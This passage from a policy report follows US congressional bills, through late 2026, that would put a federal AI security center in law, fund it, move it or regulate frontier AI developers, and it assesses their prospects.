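Lawmakers from both parties want Congress to establish the Center by statute. Obernolte argues that creating a new agency with each new administration would be unhealthy, and Kratsios has supported making the Center permanent. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and two colleagues reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports that the bill would allow the Center to develop guidance, standards and performance benchmarks, and that SIIA and Americans for Responsible Innovation support it. SIIA, a trade group, had criticized the Center's first draft of the guidance.

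The Senate bill also requires safeguards against AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. It appears closer to the subject of AI 800-1 than the other bills that would make the Center permanent. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a House discussion draft from June would have had the Center develop voluntary guidelines and best practices for AI security.

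A statute would make it harder for a president to abolish the Center, but a general instruction to write guidelines might not produce a final AI 800-1. Guidelines are already first on the Center's list of tasks, and AI 800-1 is still unfinished. Congress would probably have to name the subject and set a deadline to get a final version.

#### Spend more and perhaps move the Center

The House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act on 25 June 2026. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the Center from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million. It reported that he withdrew that amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts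 the Center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want to endanger the bill.

Obernolte's bill also calls for a study of whether to move the Center out of NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered the Department of Energy, the Department of War or the State Department because the Commerce Department's main purpose, promoting economic growth, could conflict with safety. Moving the Center could give it more authority, but it might also separate it from the NIST process of public drafts and comments that produced AI 800-1.

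#### Leave the methods to industry or private verifiers

Under the White House accord, signatory companies will develop shared standards themselves. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private methods but require companies to write risk plans, report safety incidents and accept independent reviews. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 after splitting their larger draft into separate bills.

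In the draft, Obernolte and Trahan proposed that the Center leave NIST and license the verifiers. Developers would have needed a licensed auditor but would not have had to follow its recommendations, according to Transformer. The Center would then have needed a way to judge the verifiers' competence, and might have had to write something like AI 800-1 to do so.

The dispute over state laws is a larger obstacle than the audits. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the legislation would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal rules. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the June draft's limits on state action, as did the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of labor unions, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

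MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a narrower bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have NIST work with industry on voluntary standards for stopping outsiders from extracting a model's capabilities and for using AI to defend critical infrastructure. The bill would cover part of AI 800-1's third objective and little else in that guidance.

| Bill | What it would do | Last reported step |
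|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Establish the Center in law; authorize guidance and benchmarks | Reintroduced on 26 February 2026; a Senate committee had approved an earlier version in 2024 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | Establish the Center in law; authorize $20 million a year | Committee approval on 25 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Require risk plans, incident reports and independent reviews | Introduced on 23 July 2026; Trahan was revising it in November |
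| AI Cyber Defense Act (House) | Have NIST develop voluntary standards for protecting models and for cyber defense | Introduced on 22 October 2026 |
| American AI Security Act (House) | Require NSA review before release | Introduced on 10 November 2026 |

#### Prospects in Congress

The House Science Committee approved its share of the Obernolte and Trahan package over the summer, but by mid-September none of those bills had reached the House floor. At a broadband industry conference on 17 September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and that lawmakers could combine the pieces into one bill for a vote in December, Saxena reported.

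The November elections made that plan less certain. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

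Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write such legislation, so the Center's supporters will probably try again. Until Congress acts, NIST and the administration will decide whether to finish AI 800-1.
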